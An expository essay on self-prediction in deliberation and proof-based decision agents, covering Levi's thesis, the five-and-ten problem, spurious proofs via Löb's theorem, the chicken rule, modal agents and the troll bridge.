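Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi made a broader claim, which Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi held that an agent can't know what she will choose while she is still deliberating, because knowing it would end the deliberation. Both men also held that she can't assign any probability to her options, such as a 60 per cent chance of taking one of them. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes these two kinds of prediction: a full belief about the future is true or false, whereas a judgement of probability is neither.

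The ban on probabilities extends beyond the agent's own acts. Rabinowicz points out that if an event E depends probabilistically on an act A, then

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E/¬A)] / [P(E/A) − P(E/¬A)],

where ¬A means that the agent doesn't do A. Take Newcomb's problem with the 99 per cent predictor, and let E be that the blue box is full. An agent who is 70 per cent confident of this is committed to a probability of (0.70 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01), or about 0.70, that she will take only the blue box. If she may not have a probability for her choice, she may not have one for the contents of the box either. She can still argue from dominance for taking both boxes, but causal decision theory can no longer give either option an expected utility.

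### The betting argument

Spohn and Levi both connect probability with betting. Suppose a bet on A costs C and pays S if A happens, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it. Her probability for A is then C/S. For example, if she thinks $90 is a fair price for a bet that pays $200, her probability is 0.45.

In Rabinowicz's reconstruction of Spohn's argument, Ann can do A or B, and B is better by 4. She is offered a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15. Doing A would gain her 5 from the bet, which is more than B's advantage, so she buys the bet and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 would gain her only 2, so she declines it. Yet the ratio of cost to payout, C/S, is two-thirds for both bets. Ann's willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, so no value of C/S can serve as her probability for A.

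Rabinowicz objects that betting on A isn't the same as deciding to do A. Ann should buy the first bet only if she is sure enough that she will then do A, so Spohn's argument assumes that she can predict her own choice. One can repair the argument by claiming only that the offer of a bet makes Ann think A more likely, so bets can't measure the probability she had before the offer. But a bet offered today on what she will do next week would have the same effect, and Levi accepts that people can assign probabilities to their future choices.

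Levi's own argument treats the bet and the act as a single choice. If A is better than B, then taking the bet and doing A is better than refusing the bet and doing B, even if the bet costs as much as it pays. Levi infers that Ann should accept the bet at that price, which would make her probability 1 for A and 0 for B. He also thinks that an act isn't an option for someone who is certain she won't do it. Then only the best acts would be options, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this conclusion by denying that Ann has such probabilities.

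Rabinowicz answers with the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. She is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but she isn't willing to accelerate unless she is sure that she will change lanes. Similarly, Ann may be willing to take the bet and do A, but unwilling to take the bet without knowing what she will do next.

Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure a deliberating agent's probabilities for her options in the usual way. He thinks this shows a weakness in the measure, since a probability is basically a degree of belief. He also describes a betting arrangement that could still measure them. Ann commits to a bet at a stated price without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell it, so the commitment gives her no reason to favour either act. If she judges such commitments by the worse of the two possibilities, she will accept only when C/S equals her probability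 for A. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this uncertain about which side of a bet they will be on.

### Having a prediction and using it

Spohn also argued that probabilities for acts have no role in a decision, because the agent chooses the act she likes most, however likely it is. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, explains why the probability of a choice is no reason for or against it. Suppose you think you will probably stay in bed, and you take this as a reason to get up. If it persuades you, you no longer think you will stay in bed, so you no longer have that reason. The prediction doesn't count in favour of staying in bed either.

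James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, agrees that it is always a fallacy to argue "I am likely to do A, so I should do A". But he sees no need to ban agents from assigning probabilities to their own acts, because the formulas for expected utility don't use those probabilities. The causal formula does use the agent's credences about the world, which can depend on what she expects to do. In Newcomb's problem, this changes the value of both options equally. In Death in Damascus, a case that Rabinowicz discusses, it can change which option is better. A man must choose between two places, and Death, who is good at predicting people, is waiting in one of them. The more confident the man is that he will go to one place, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the more reason he has to choose the other.

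Rabinowicz thinks that examples like this count against Spohn, because we need probabilities for acts to describe how the deliberation shifts back and forth. Spohn told him that decision theory was never meant to describe the process of deliberating. Probabilities for acts can also save effort, since there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive option one is unlikely to choose. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the whole thesis, including the arguments from betting and from agency, and suggests many other theoretical uses for these probabilities.

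They may disagree partly because they have different claims in mind. Vavova introduces the slogan as a claim about what it is rational to take into account while deliberating, whereas Hájek understands it as a claim about which credences the agent can rationally have. Gaifman's cases support only a restriction on what the agent takes into account. He calls it harmless to assign probabilities to one's choices as long as those probabilities don't affect the deliberation. Eve gets into difficulty because she uses her choice to decide how far to trust Cassandra.

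### Being certain and still having to decide

Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, defends a narrower version of Levi's thesis. If Ann decides to mow the lawn and therefore knows that she will, her knowledge is harmless because it comes from her deliberation. But if she is certain of it from another source, such as a brain scan or an oracle, Baker thinks she can't rationally deliberate about it, because deliberating would be pointless. An omniscient being would be certain of all its acts in this way, so Baker concludes that no perfectly rational agent could be omniscient.

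Baker credits David Hunt with an obvious objection. The fact that Ann will do something doesn't mean that she would do it whatever she decided. Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) relies on the same distinction. Everyone will die someday whatever they decide, so it makes no sense to deliberate about whether to die. But an outcome can be certain and still depend on a decision, if it is certain what the decision will be.

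Hieronymi imagines someone whose therapist confidently predicts that she will adopt a child. She trusts the therapist and now expects to adopt, but she doesn't yet see why she should, and hasn't decided. As she gradually comes to see the reasons, she doesn't need to forget the prediction. If anything, she becomes more confident that the therapist knows her well. In Hieronymi's view, whether she will adopt and whether to adopt are different questions. Evidence about her behaviour bears on whether she will, and what is good or bad about adopting bears on whether to. Hieronymi therefore sees no need to assign prediction and decision to separate standpoints, as philosophers influenced by Kant often do.

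This is a good answer to Baker's question about what the point of deliberating would be. The therapist expects the woman to weigh the reasons and so decide to adopt. If trusting the prediction led her to stop weighing them, it might not come true. But this answer doesn't help Eve, because Cassandra's prediction changes how much Eve should trust the advice she is acting on, whereas the therapist's leaves the reasons for adopting unchanged.

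### Predicting one's own later choices

Levi's thesis covers only the choice the agent is making now, but people often have to predict their later choices. Rabinowicz gives a game in which the first player can stop at once, which gives each player 9, or pass. The second player can then stop, which gives both nothing, or pass back. If the second player passes back, the first player chooses between nothing for both and 10 for each. She should pass at the start only if she expects to choose the 10 at the end.

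It is harder to say what she should do if she expects to choose badly. White imagines someone who wants to call her mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel. Calling and being kind would be best, calling and being cruel worst, and emailing somewhere in between. White thinks it is permissible for the daughter to send the email. Berislav Marušić calls it evasion to predict something one ought to be deciding. White replies that the daughter can admit both that she would be responsible for her cruelty and that she can't make sure now that she will be kind later.

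But predicting a failure doesn't justify every choice that would be better than the failure. White's Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, while it will make him popular. Becoming popular was never a good enough reason to betray her, and expecting to betray her later doesn't make it one. The email, by contrast, spares the mother's feelings, which is also a reason to call and be kind. White therefore proposes that a predicted failure can justify a second-best choice only on grounds that don't count against the best one. Pierre could tell the secret now if he would otherwise tell it later and harm his friend more.

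### Outside predictors and incompleteness

Levi's reasons don't apply to an outside observer, who can predict a choice without having to make it. But Askell argues in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* that even an observer with full information about a deterministic agent isn't guaranteed to be able to predict every choice. The example is Bob, who, like the box with two lights, acts against any prediction he is shown. This claim is weaker than Levi's because it allows a deliberating agent to predict some of her own choices. Askell thinks the limit shouldn't worry us much, because the predictions that fail are ones that affect what they predict.

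Neither limit depends on an incompleteness theorem. Eve's calculation is finite, like Ann's comparison of 5 with 10, so its result is provable whatever weight she gives Cassandra's opinion. Adding axioms can let a formal system prove a sentence it could neither prove nor disprove before, but it wouldn't help Eve, because she would still get −0.86 and 0.36. Her sister, using the same axioms and information, could estimate how likely Eve is to lend. Eve could have done so herself the day before, if Levi is right about future choices. The restriction applies to Eve only while she is deliberating, because she is then deciding what to do by comparing the options, and a forecast of her choice is not evidence about which option is better.

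The comparison with Gödel and Löb also fails for predictions that support themselves. Henkin's sentence is provable by Löb's theorem, but Gaifman's principle excludes Jonah's self-confirming prediction as well as Cassandra's. The chicken rule, under which an agent takes any act that it proves it will not take, is formally closer to Levi's thesis.

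## Five dollars or ten: an agent that proves things about its own choice

An agent that believes only what it has proved can get an easy choice wrong. Suppose it can take either a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note, and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the rules of the offer, and it searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) of what it gets if it takes each note. Depending on how it searches, it may take the 5, and the chicken rule is one way to prevent this.

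Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, present the problem with two short programs. The program U stands for the world. It returns 10 if the agent takes the 10, and 5 if the agent takes the 5. The program A is the agent. Each program can refer to the code of both, by a construction like the one in the diagonal lemma. Write A = 5 for "the agent takes the 5" and U = 5 for "the agent gets 5 dollars". The agent works like this:

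1. It spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the 5.
3. Otherwise it takes the 10.

One would expect the agent to find nothing in favour of the 5 and to end up at line 3. But let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0),

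where the arrows are material conditionals. Now suppose that P is provable.

1. The agent finds a proof of P, or finds some other proof that favours the 5 first. Either way, it takes the 5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.

This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry it out and prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent therefore finds a proof that favours the 5 and takes the 5.

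PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, directly from the code of U. Together with P, this implies that the agent doesn't take the 10. There is no contradiction, because the agent indeed doesn't take it.

### Search length and search order

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but this agent eventually stops searching, so line 1 of the argument holds only if the agent searches long enough to reach the proof. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length covers this case, provided the limit is high enough. With a very low limit, the agent finds no proof and takes the 10, so giving it more time to search can reduce its winnings from 10 dollars to 5.

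The design is also lopsided, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the search ends if the agent proves that the 5 is better but not if it proves that the 10 is better. Suppose instead that the agent stops at the first proof of any sentence of this form and takes whichever note has the higher payoff in that sentence. Then the agent could take the 10 even if P were provable, because it might first find a proof of the correct sentence, with x = 5 and y = 10.

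*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an online post, objects to the whole argument. It argues that the agent either stops at the first relevant proof, in which case it can't infer from "P is provable" that it will act on P, or is built to look for P alone, in which case it is strange and its behaviour is unsurprising. The objection is correct about proof-searching agents in general. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is less strange than the second kind, since it would act on a proof of any sentence that favours the 5 and otherwise take the 10. But the argument still depends on the agent acting only on proofs for one side.

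Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with known search order* (2014) marks the steps that need this kind of information, using an agent that searches for the payoff of each act separately. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5. PA then proves that it doesn't take the 10, and so proves A = 10 → U = 0. If the agent would find that proof before any proof of A = 10 → U = 10, it assigns the 10 a value of 0 and takes the 5. Löb's theorem then yields a proof that it takes the 5, but only if PA can prove that the agent would find the proofs in that order. Without this restriction, the same argument would also yield a proof that the agent takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

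Searching for short proofs first leads the agent to take the 10 in this simple game, but it isn't a reliable safeguard, because spurious proofs can be short too.

### Handing the agent a valid proof

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and checks it. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory.) If the proof is valid and shows that some act yields u and that not doing it yields at most u, the agent does that act. Otherwise, it decides by its own methods.

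In the five-and-ten problem, let X be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5". A program Q searches all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then gives that proof to the agent. The definitions of X and Q refer to each other, because X describes an agent that receives its proof from Q, and Q searches for a proof of X.

If X is provable, Q finds a proof, the agent confirms that it is valid, and the agent takes the 5. The first half of X is then true because the agent gets 5, and the second half is true because it takes the 5. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q's search therefore succeeds, and the agent takes the 5 when it could have had 10.

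Here only Q is built to look for one particular sentence, while the agent accepts a valid proof whichever act it favours. So checking that a proof is valid doesn't protect the agent, and Slepnev concludes that valid arguments can make such an agent do anything.

A search program could produce the same result by accident. Suppose U has to complete a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A proof that the 10 is better has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof doesn't need to include it, since it relies on the agent never taking the 10. If the search starts with acts that are likely to have short proofs, it may find the spurious one first. If the long calculation leads to a payment of 0 instead of 10, the agent may make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

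### What went wrong

The proof of P is valid, and P is true. But the agent mistakenly treats the second half of P as a statement about what would happen if it took the 10. Taking the 10 would cause U to return 10, so the counterfactual "if the agent took the 10, it would get 0" is false. The second half of P is a material conditional, which is true only because the agent does not take the 10.

An outside analyst can derive from the code that the agent takes the 5, and also see from the code of U that the 10 would have paid more. The agent's modelling consists of its search. P is provable before anyone runs the program, but the agent takes the 5 only because it finds the proof.

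The online post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a simpler diagnosis. Under the rules of the game, P is equivalent to "the agent takes the 5", because both halves of P are true if the agent takes the 5, and the second half is false if it takes the 10. So the rule "take the 5 if you can prove P" amounts to "take the 5 if you can prove that you will take the 5". An agent with that rule resembles the machine that raises a flag if it finds a proof that it will do so, and Löb's theorem guarantees that both find their proofs. Put this way, the rule is obviously bad, because a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it.

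Demski and Garrabrant stress that neither further thought nor experience corrects the error. The agent takes the 5 and gets 5, as it expected. It never takes the 10, so it never sees that its estimate of the 10 was wrong.

### Uncertainty and random exploration

Some doubt about its own choice may not prevent the trouble that a proof about that choice causes for an agent. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the same argument within that 95 per cent.

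Uncertainty about its own choice can also lead an agent to choose for bad reasons. In one example, an agent almost always goes left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would also do other harmful things. It therefore expects going right to be disastrous, so it goes left. Its probability of going right is above zero, so the conditional probabilities are well defined, but they describe the effects of the damage, and the agent needs to know the effects of going right.

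Another remedy is to have the agent sometimes act at random, so that it learns from experience what each act leads to. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will do so, and Demski and Garrabrant suggest making it switch to another act whenever it becomes too confident of its choice. Even then, it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. In their example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but the interviewer would detect a settled policy of stealing and reject the applicant.

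### The chicken rule

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent that can't find spurious proofs. Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov developed the idea together, and the rule that makes it work is Nesov's. The agent uses a formal system S, such as PA, and can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether S proves a given sentence. It chooses as follows:

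1. For each act a, it asks whether S proves that it will not do a. If S does, the agent does a immediately.
2. For each act a, it finds a payoff u such that S proves "if A = a, then U = u". If there is no such payoff for some act, it gives up.
3. It does the act with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule. Slepnev calls it playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

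Slepnev applies the agent to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The program U calls A twice, once to predict the agent's choice and once to carry it out. A = 1 means the agent takes only the blue box, and A = 2 means it takes both. U puts 1,000,000 in the blue box if A = 1 and nothing if A = 2, and the other box always holds 1,000.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000.

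The proof substitutes a value for A in both places where U calls it. If the value is 1, the blue box is full and the agent takes only that box, so U returns 1,000,000. If the value is 2, the blue box is empty and U returns 1,000. The proof does not depend on how the agent makes its choice.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either act.

Suppose S proved A = 1 → U = 42. By Lemma 1, it also proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000. U can't be both, so S proves A ≠ 1. The chicken rule then makes the agent take only the blue box, so A = 1, and S has proved something false. (If S also proved A ≠ 2 and the agent checked that first, it would take both boxes, and S would again have proved something false.) A sound system proves nothing false, so it doesn't prove A = 1 → U = 42. The same argument works for any other wrong payoff and for the other act.

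The agent therefore finds that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so it takes one box and gets the million. In the five-and-ten problem, it finds in the same way that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, so it takes the ten.

More generally, if S is sound, it never proves that the agent won't do a given act, since the agent would respond by doing it. S therefore doesn't prove which act the agent will do either, because that would imply that it won't do the others. The agent would respond to a proof about its choice as the box with two lights responds to a prediction, but it never has to, because a sound S never produces such a proof.

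A Gödel-style limit does apply to this agent's knowledge of its own choice. An outside analyst who accepts that S is sound may derive that the agent takes one box, but S can't derive this. Ann's choice depends on a finite comparison of two sums, while this agent's choice depends on the oracle's answers. S can confirm a "yes" by producing the proof, but it can't in general confirm a "no". If S proved that even one sentence has no proof in S, it would prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem it can't do unless it is inconsistent.

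The method also handles a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the agent. If both players run A, S proves that each gets 2 if A cooperates and 1 if A defects, so they cooperate. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because its conditionals take into account any part of U that S can prove always returns the same output as A. In such cases, this provides the procedure that functional decision theory lacked for finding what depends on the algorithm's output. In the discussion of the post, Slepnev called the case of players with different algorithms moderately difficult and said he had no approach for players with different payoffs.

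### The price of the rule

No computer can serve as the oracle. An oracle for provability in PA would also solve the halting problem, since whenever a program halts, PA proves that it does. But a program can search proofs up to a fixed length. Suppose the first step searches proofs up to some length, and the second step searches only proofs short enough that any two can be combined into one within the first limit. Short proofs of a spurious conditional and the correct one would then combine into a proof that the agent won't do some act, and the first step would find it. The agent would then do the act, and S would have proved something false. So if S is sound and the correct conditionals have short proofs, the agent finds only those conditionals.

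S can prove what this limited agent does because the agent's run is finite, but the proof must be longer than the limit. The agent would therefore have to search for longer than it does to learn its choice in advance. Slepnev objects to limited searches because the limit is arbitrary, since nothing in the decision problem determines it.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make S inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader pointed out the mistake. For example, if PA is consistent, then PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent, because by Gödel's second theorem PA can't disprove that axiom. But the axiom is false, so the extended theory isn't sound.

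Suppose an agent with this system faces the five-and-ten problem and checks the 10 first. S proves that S is inconsistent, and hence that S proves every sentence, including "the agent does not take the 10". S therefore proves that the chicken rule makes the agent take the 10, and so that the agent doesn't take the 5. The oracle correctly reports that S has no proof that the agent won't take the 10, and then that S has a proof that it won't take the 5. The chicken rule therefore makes the agent take the 5, regardless of what the two notes are worth.

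The agent does not need full soundness. We can also write the agent as a formula of arithmetic, with "PA proves that" in place of each question to the oracle, so that its choice is a mathematical fact. The chicken rule then never applies as long as PA remains consistent when we add the axiom that PA is consistent. The system in the last example fails this condition because it proves its own inconsistency.

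Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent with the chicken rule seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and wonders whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its program. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to do any act to which the agent assigns probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal. The act would then have an evidential value, but that value would depend on what the agent expects in a case it considers almost impossible.

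The rule's guarantee also covers only what S can prove, and an agent may learn about its choice in other ways. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only when it is about to choose it, so a brain scan can show that it will choose the 5. If the agent saw the scan and applied the chicken rule to it, the agent would take the 10, and the scan would no longer reliably predict its choice. If the agent applied the rule only to proofs, it could be certain of taking the 5 but unable to say what that implies about the 10.

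### Which search orders lead to the best act

Benson-Tilsen asks how an agent without the chicken rule behaves if it has an oracle and knows its own search order. For each act, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one that PA proves the act implies. It then does the act whose kept payoff is highest. He assumes that the agent's payoff depends only on its act, and that PA can prove the true payoff of each act.

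He first shows that the agent always keeps either the true payoff of an act or the first payoff on its list. If the agent finds a proof of a false payoff, PA also proves the true one, so PA proves that the agent won't do the act. PA then proves every conditional about the act, including the one with the first payoff on the list.

For two acts with different payoffs, and leaving ties aside, his main theorem comes to this. The agent does the worse act if the first payoff it tries for the better act is lower than two other numbers: the true payoff of the worse act, and the first payoff it tries for the worse act. Otherwise it does the better act. For the two notes, this gives:

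| First payoff tried for the 5 | First payoff tried for the 10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the 5 |
| 10 | 0 | the 5 |
| 0 | 5 | the 10 |
| 5 | 10 | the 10 |
| 10 | 10 | the 10 |

In the first two rows, suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent then values the 10 at 0 and the 5 at 5 or more, so it doesn't take the 10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. This argument fails in the last two rows because the agent first checks whether the 10 pays 10, and PA proves that it does.

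An agent that doesn't know the payoffs in advance can't choose its search order to suit them. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only strategy that then guarantees the best act is to start every list with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol for infinity. If PA proved that an agent using this strategy would not do some act, the agent would value that act as highly as possible. He considers this a form of the chicken rule, and takes the result as some evidence that logically omniscient agents may have to limit their self-knowledge. The result covers agents of this one simple design, in worlds where the payoff depends only on what the agent does.

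### Choice in provability logic

Starting with the highest payoff also makes the explicit chicken rule unnecessary. Slepnev uses this idea in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, where the agent and the world are formulas of provability logic, the logic of □. In a set of slides, Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, explains the approach with an offer of chocolate. Let A be true if the agent says "yes", and U be true if it gets chocolate. The agent says "yes" if it can prove that saying "yes" leads to chocolate, and otherwise says "no":

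A ↔ □(A → U).

If saying "yes" gets the agent chocolate and saying "no" doesn't, then U ↔ A. A → U is then trivially provable, so A is true and the agent gets its chocolate.

Now reverse the offer, so that U ↔ ¬A. Then A → U becomes A → ¬A, which is equivalent to ¬A, so A ↔ □¬A. The agent says "yes" if and only if PA proves that it says "no". Like Gödel's sentence, ¬A is equivalent to its own unprovability, so PA doesn't prove it if PA is consistent. An inconsistent PA proves everything, including ¬A. Hence A ↔ □⊥, meaning the agent says "yes" if and only if PA is inconsistent. Assuming that PA is consistent, the agent says "no" and gets the chocolate. But PA can't prove that the agent says "no", because that statement is equivalent to PA's consistency.

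These definitions are circular, since A appears on both sides, but a theorem of provability logic guarantees that they have a solution. As van Benthem states it, if a letter appears in a formula only inside □, then some formula without that letter solves the equation. A mechanical procedure finds the solution, and any two solutions are logically equivalent. The agent's choice is therefore well defined, and one can compute it without an oracle.

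For more than two acts or outcomes, the agent finds every sentence of the form "if I do a, the outcome is o" that PA proves, and does the act paired with the best outcome. If two acts tie, it does the one that comes first in a fixed list. The agent with the oracle looked for only one payoff per act, so a spurious low payoff could have misled it. This agent considers every provable payoff, so a spurious low one makes no difference as long as the true one is also provable. A spurious proof that an act leads to the best outcome would make the agent do that act, unless another act also provably led to the best outcome. But if the agent did the act, it would get that outcome because PA is sound, so the proof would not be spurious.

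Slepnev's post describes the approach as making spurious conditionals harmless. A comment on the post gives an example in which the agent proves one. Suppose the 10 comes before the 5 in the agent's list. PA proves that taking the 10 leads to the best outcome, so it also proves that the agent takes the 10. PA then proves that the agent doesn't take the 5, and hence the spurious conditional "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 10". This does no harm, since the agent already has the best outcome. The commenter concludes that the agent either gets the best available outcome or finds no spurious conditionals.

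This example is evidence against the view that a proof-based agent can't know its own choice in advance. PA proves that the agent will take the 10, and the agent still takes it. If we put the 5 first in the list, the agent takes the 5 only if PA proves that taking it yields 10, or equivalently, that the agent doesn't take it. As with the reversed offer of chocolate, this happens only if PA is inconsistent. So the agent again takes the 10, but now PA can't prove that it will. The way the agent breaks ties doesn't affect its choice here, but it determines whether Gödel's second theorem prevents the agent from proving what it will choose.

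Even this agent fails in some problems where the payoff depends only on the act. A diagonal argument gives a problem that pays 5 for whichever act the agent does in that same problem and 10 for any other. An agent with a different procedure could earn 10. For every problem in which PA can prove that only the act matters, there are finitely many true axioms that, when added to PA, lead the agent to make the best choice. These axioms can state what each act pays. This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument, because an agent with new axioms is a different agent, and the problem still pays 5 for the old agent's act.

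### What the agent means by "if I took the 5"

All of these agents still compare their options using material conditionals. The chicken rule and the search for the best outcome only control which conditionals the agent can prove or act on. When the agent with the oracle takes the 10, "if it takes the 5, it gets a million" is true, just as it was for Ann. The agent ignores this conditional because S doesn't prove it. Slepnev says that nobody can state exactly how a "silly" counterfactual differs from a "serious" one. He claims only that his agent takes whichever act its formal system proves best, if there is one.

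A reader suggested calling a conditional silly if its shortest proof goes through refuting the antecedent or through proving the consequent alone. Slepnev answered that tampering with the formal system could make some proofs longer and so lead this criterion into another Löbian trap. The same reader noticed that the proof of Lemma 1 needs no information about A, and wondered whether that could be a sufficient test for a serious conditional. This test does distinguish the correct conditionals in the five-and-ten problem from P, whose proof relies on what the agent does when it finds a proof.

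*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a more direct solution. For each act, the agent imagines a copy of itself that does that act at this decision regardless of its reasoning, and works out how well the copy does. The copy that takes the $10 gets $10, and the agent never has to suppose anything impossible. This is close to the usual way of working out an act's effects from structural equations, which is to replace the equation for the act and keep the rest.

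The method requires someone to decide where to put the copy. In Newcomb's problem, replacing only the agent that opens the boxes gives causal decision theory's answer, and replacing the predicted agent as well gives functional decision theory's. Benson-Tilsen agrees that substituting different policies for the agent gives the right payoffs in his setting, but he keeps the problematic conditionals because he wants to understand agents that can deduce where else their own algorithm is running.

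Demski and Garrabrant similarly argue that the right answer looks obvious to us because we describe the problem first and then put an agent into it, so we have already divided the world into the agent and everything else. An agent that is part of the world has to find this division for itself. They also observe that people manage without a theory. Someone who is going to take the 10 may think "I'd have to be blind to take the 5", which is a strange prediction but does no harm, since it is about the option they are rejecting. The formal agent takes the 5 because its strange belief is about the better option.

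Provability logic shows that, for the agent with the 5 first in its list, "I take the 5" is provably equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". The same is true of an agent that uses PA with the chicken rule and checks the 5 first. When either agent considers what it would get by taking the 5, it is in effect considering what it would get if PA were inconsistent. This makes no difference here, because the 5-dollar note is worth 5 dollars either way. It matters in the troll bridge problem, where the payoff depends on whether the agent's formal system is consistent, and the chicken rule doesn't help there.

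## The troll bridge: a proof about crossing that stops the agent from crossing

An agent that handles the five-and-ten problem correctly can still turn down an easy gain because of something it proves about itself. Demski describes the best-known example in *Troll Bridge* and credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. The agent has to cross a river, either through the water, which is safe but unpleasant, or over a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic.

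To make this precise, Demski has the agent reason in PA and the troll act exactly when PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent PA would prove that any act is a good idea, so an agent that relied on it could cross for no good reason at all. The payoffs are:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent crosses the bridge** | 10 | −10 |
| **The agent takes the stream** | 0 | 0 |

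Hardly any mathematician doubts that PA is consistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe. Like Slepnev's agent in provability logic, this one chooses the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Since it can easily prove that the stream yields 0, it in effect crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise takes the stream.

### The derivation

Let C be "the agent crosses", and let D be the material conditional "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

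1. Suppose that PA proves D, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields 10. So PA also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10".
3. The agent can't get both −10 and 10, so PA proves that it doesn't cross.
4. PA can also verify the proof that the agent found, and can derive from the agent's code that it crosses when it finds such a proof. So PA proves that it does cross.
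5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves D, then D is true. This argument uses only the rules of the problem and the agent's code, so PA proves □D → D.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

Demski's post skips line 4, which a reader filled in. The post also applies Löb's theorem under the assumption that the agent crosses, and another reader objected that this isn't valid in general. The theorem requires PA to prove □D → D without further assumptions. Applying the theorem to the whole conditional, as above, avoids the problem.

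If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing yields 10, because lines 3 to 5 would then give a contradiction. The agent takes the stream and gets 0.

Gödel's second theorem gives a shorter proof of D. If the agent crosses, PA has proved both that it crosses and that crossing yields 10. PA has therefore proved that the troll won't act, and so has proved its own consistency. By the theorem, PA can do that only if it is inconsistent, so the troll acts. Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" to the agent's system doesn't help if the troll then checks the consistency of the extended system.

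Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves that crossing yields 10, and the agent crosses. So "the agent crosses" is provably equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it can't prove that the agent will take the stream, because it would then prove its own consistency. An outside analyst who accepts that PA is consistent can derive that the agent takes the stream and that the bridge was safe. The agent's modelling leads it to prove D and then refuse to cross. Crossing would have caused a gain of 10, because nothing the agent does affects whether PA is consistent.

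That last claim holds for the formal version. If a cosmic ray made the agent cross, PA would still be consistent and the agent would get its 10. In the original story, though, a cosmic ray is not a good reason to cross, so the troll might well act.

### Should the agent act on the proof?

Demski doesn't object to the agent's refusal to cross. This agent acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that crossing would end in disaster seems wrong, because one would expect it to be unsure. If the agent treats D as a counterfactual, it is reasoning as if crossing the bridge could make PA inconsistent.

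A commenter on the post argues that the agent makes an inference that only an observer should make. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding what to do, so it should consider only what crossing would cause. The consistency of its logic affects whether it crosses, but not the other way around.

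Another commenter thinks that the reasoning is sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has therefore proved its own consistency, which means that it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. This doesn't require the agent to believe that it controls its own sanity. If a man would jump off a roof only after wrongly "proving" that jumping was wise, his jumping would show that he was already insane.

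Demski replied with the example of a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she decides against it. This seems backwards, because she should work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is foolish. After some argument, Demski conceded that if a move looks foolish on independent grounds, it can be reasonable to expect more foolish moves after it. But it is a mistake to call the move foolish only because one expects later errors, and to expect those errors only because the move is foolish.

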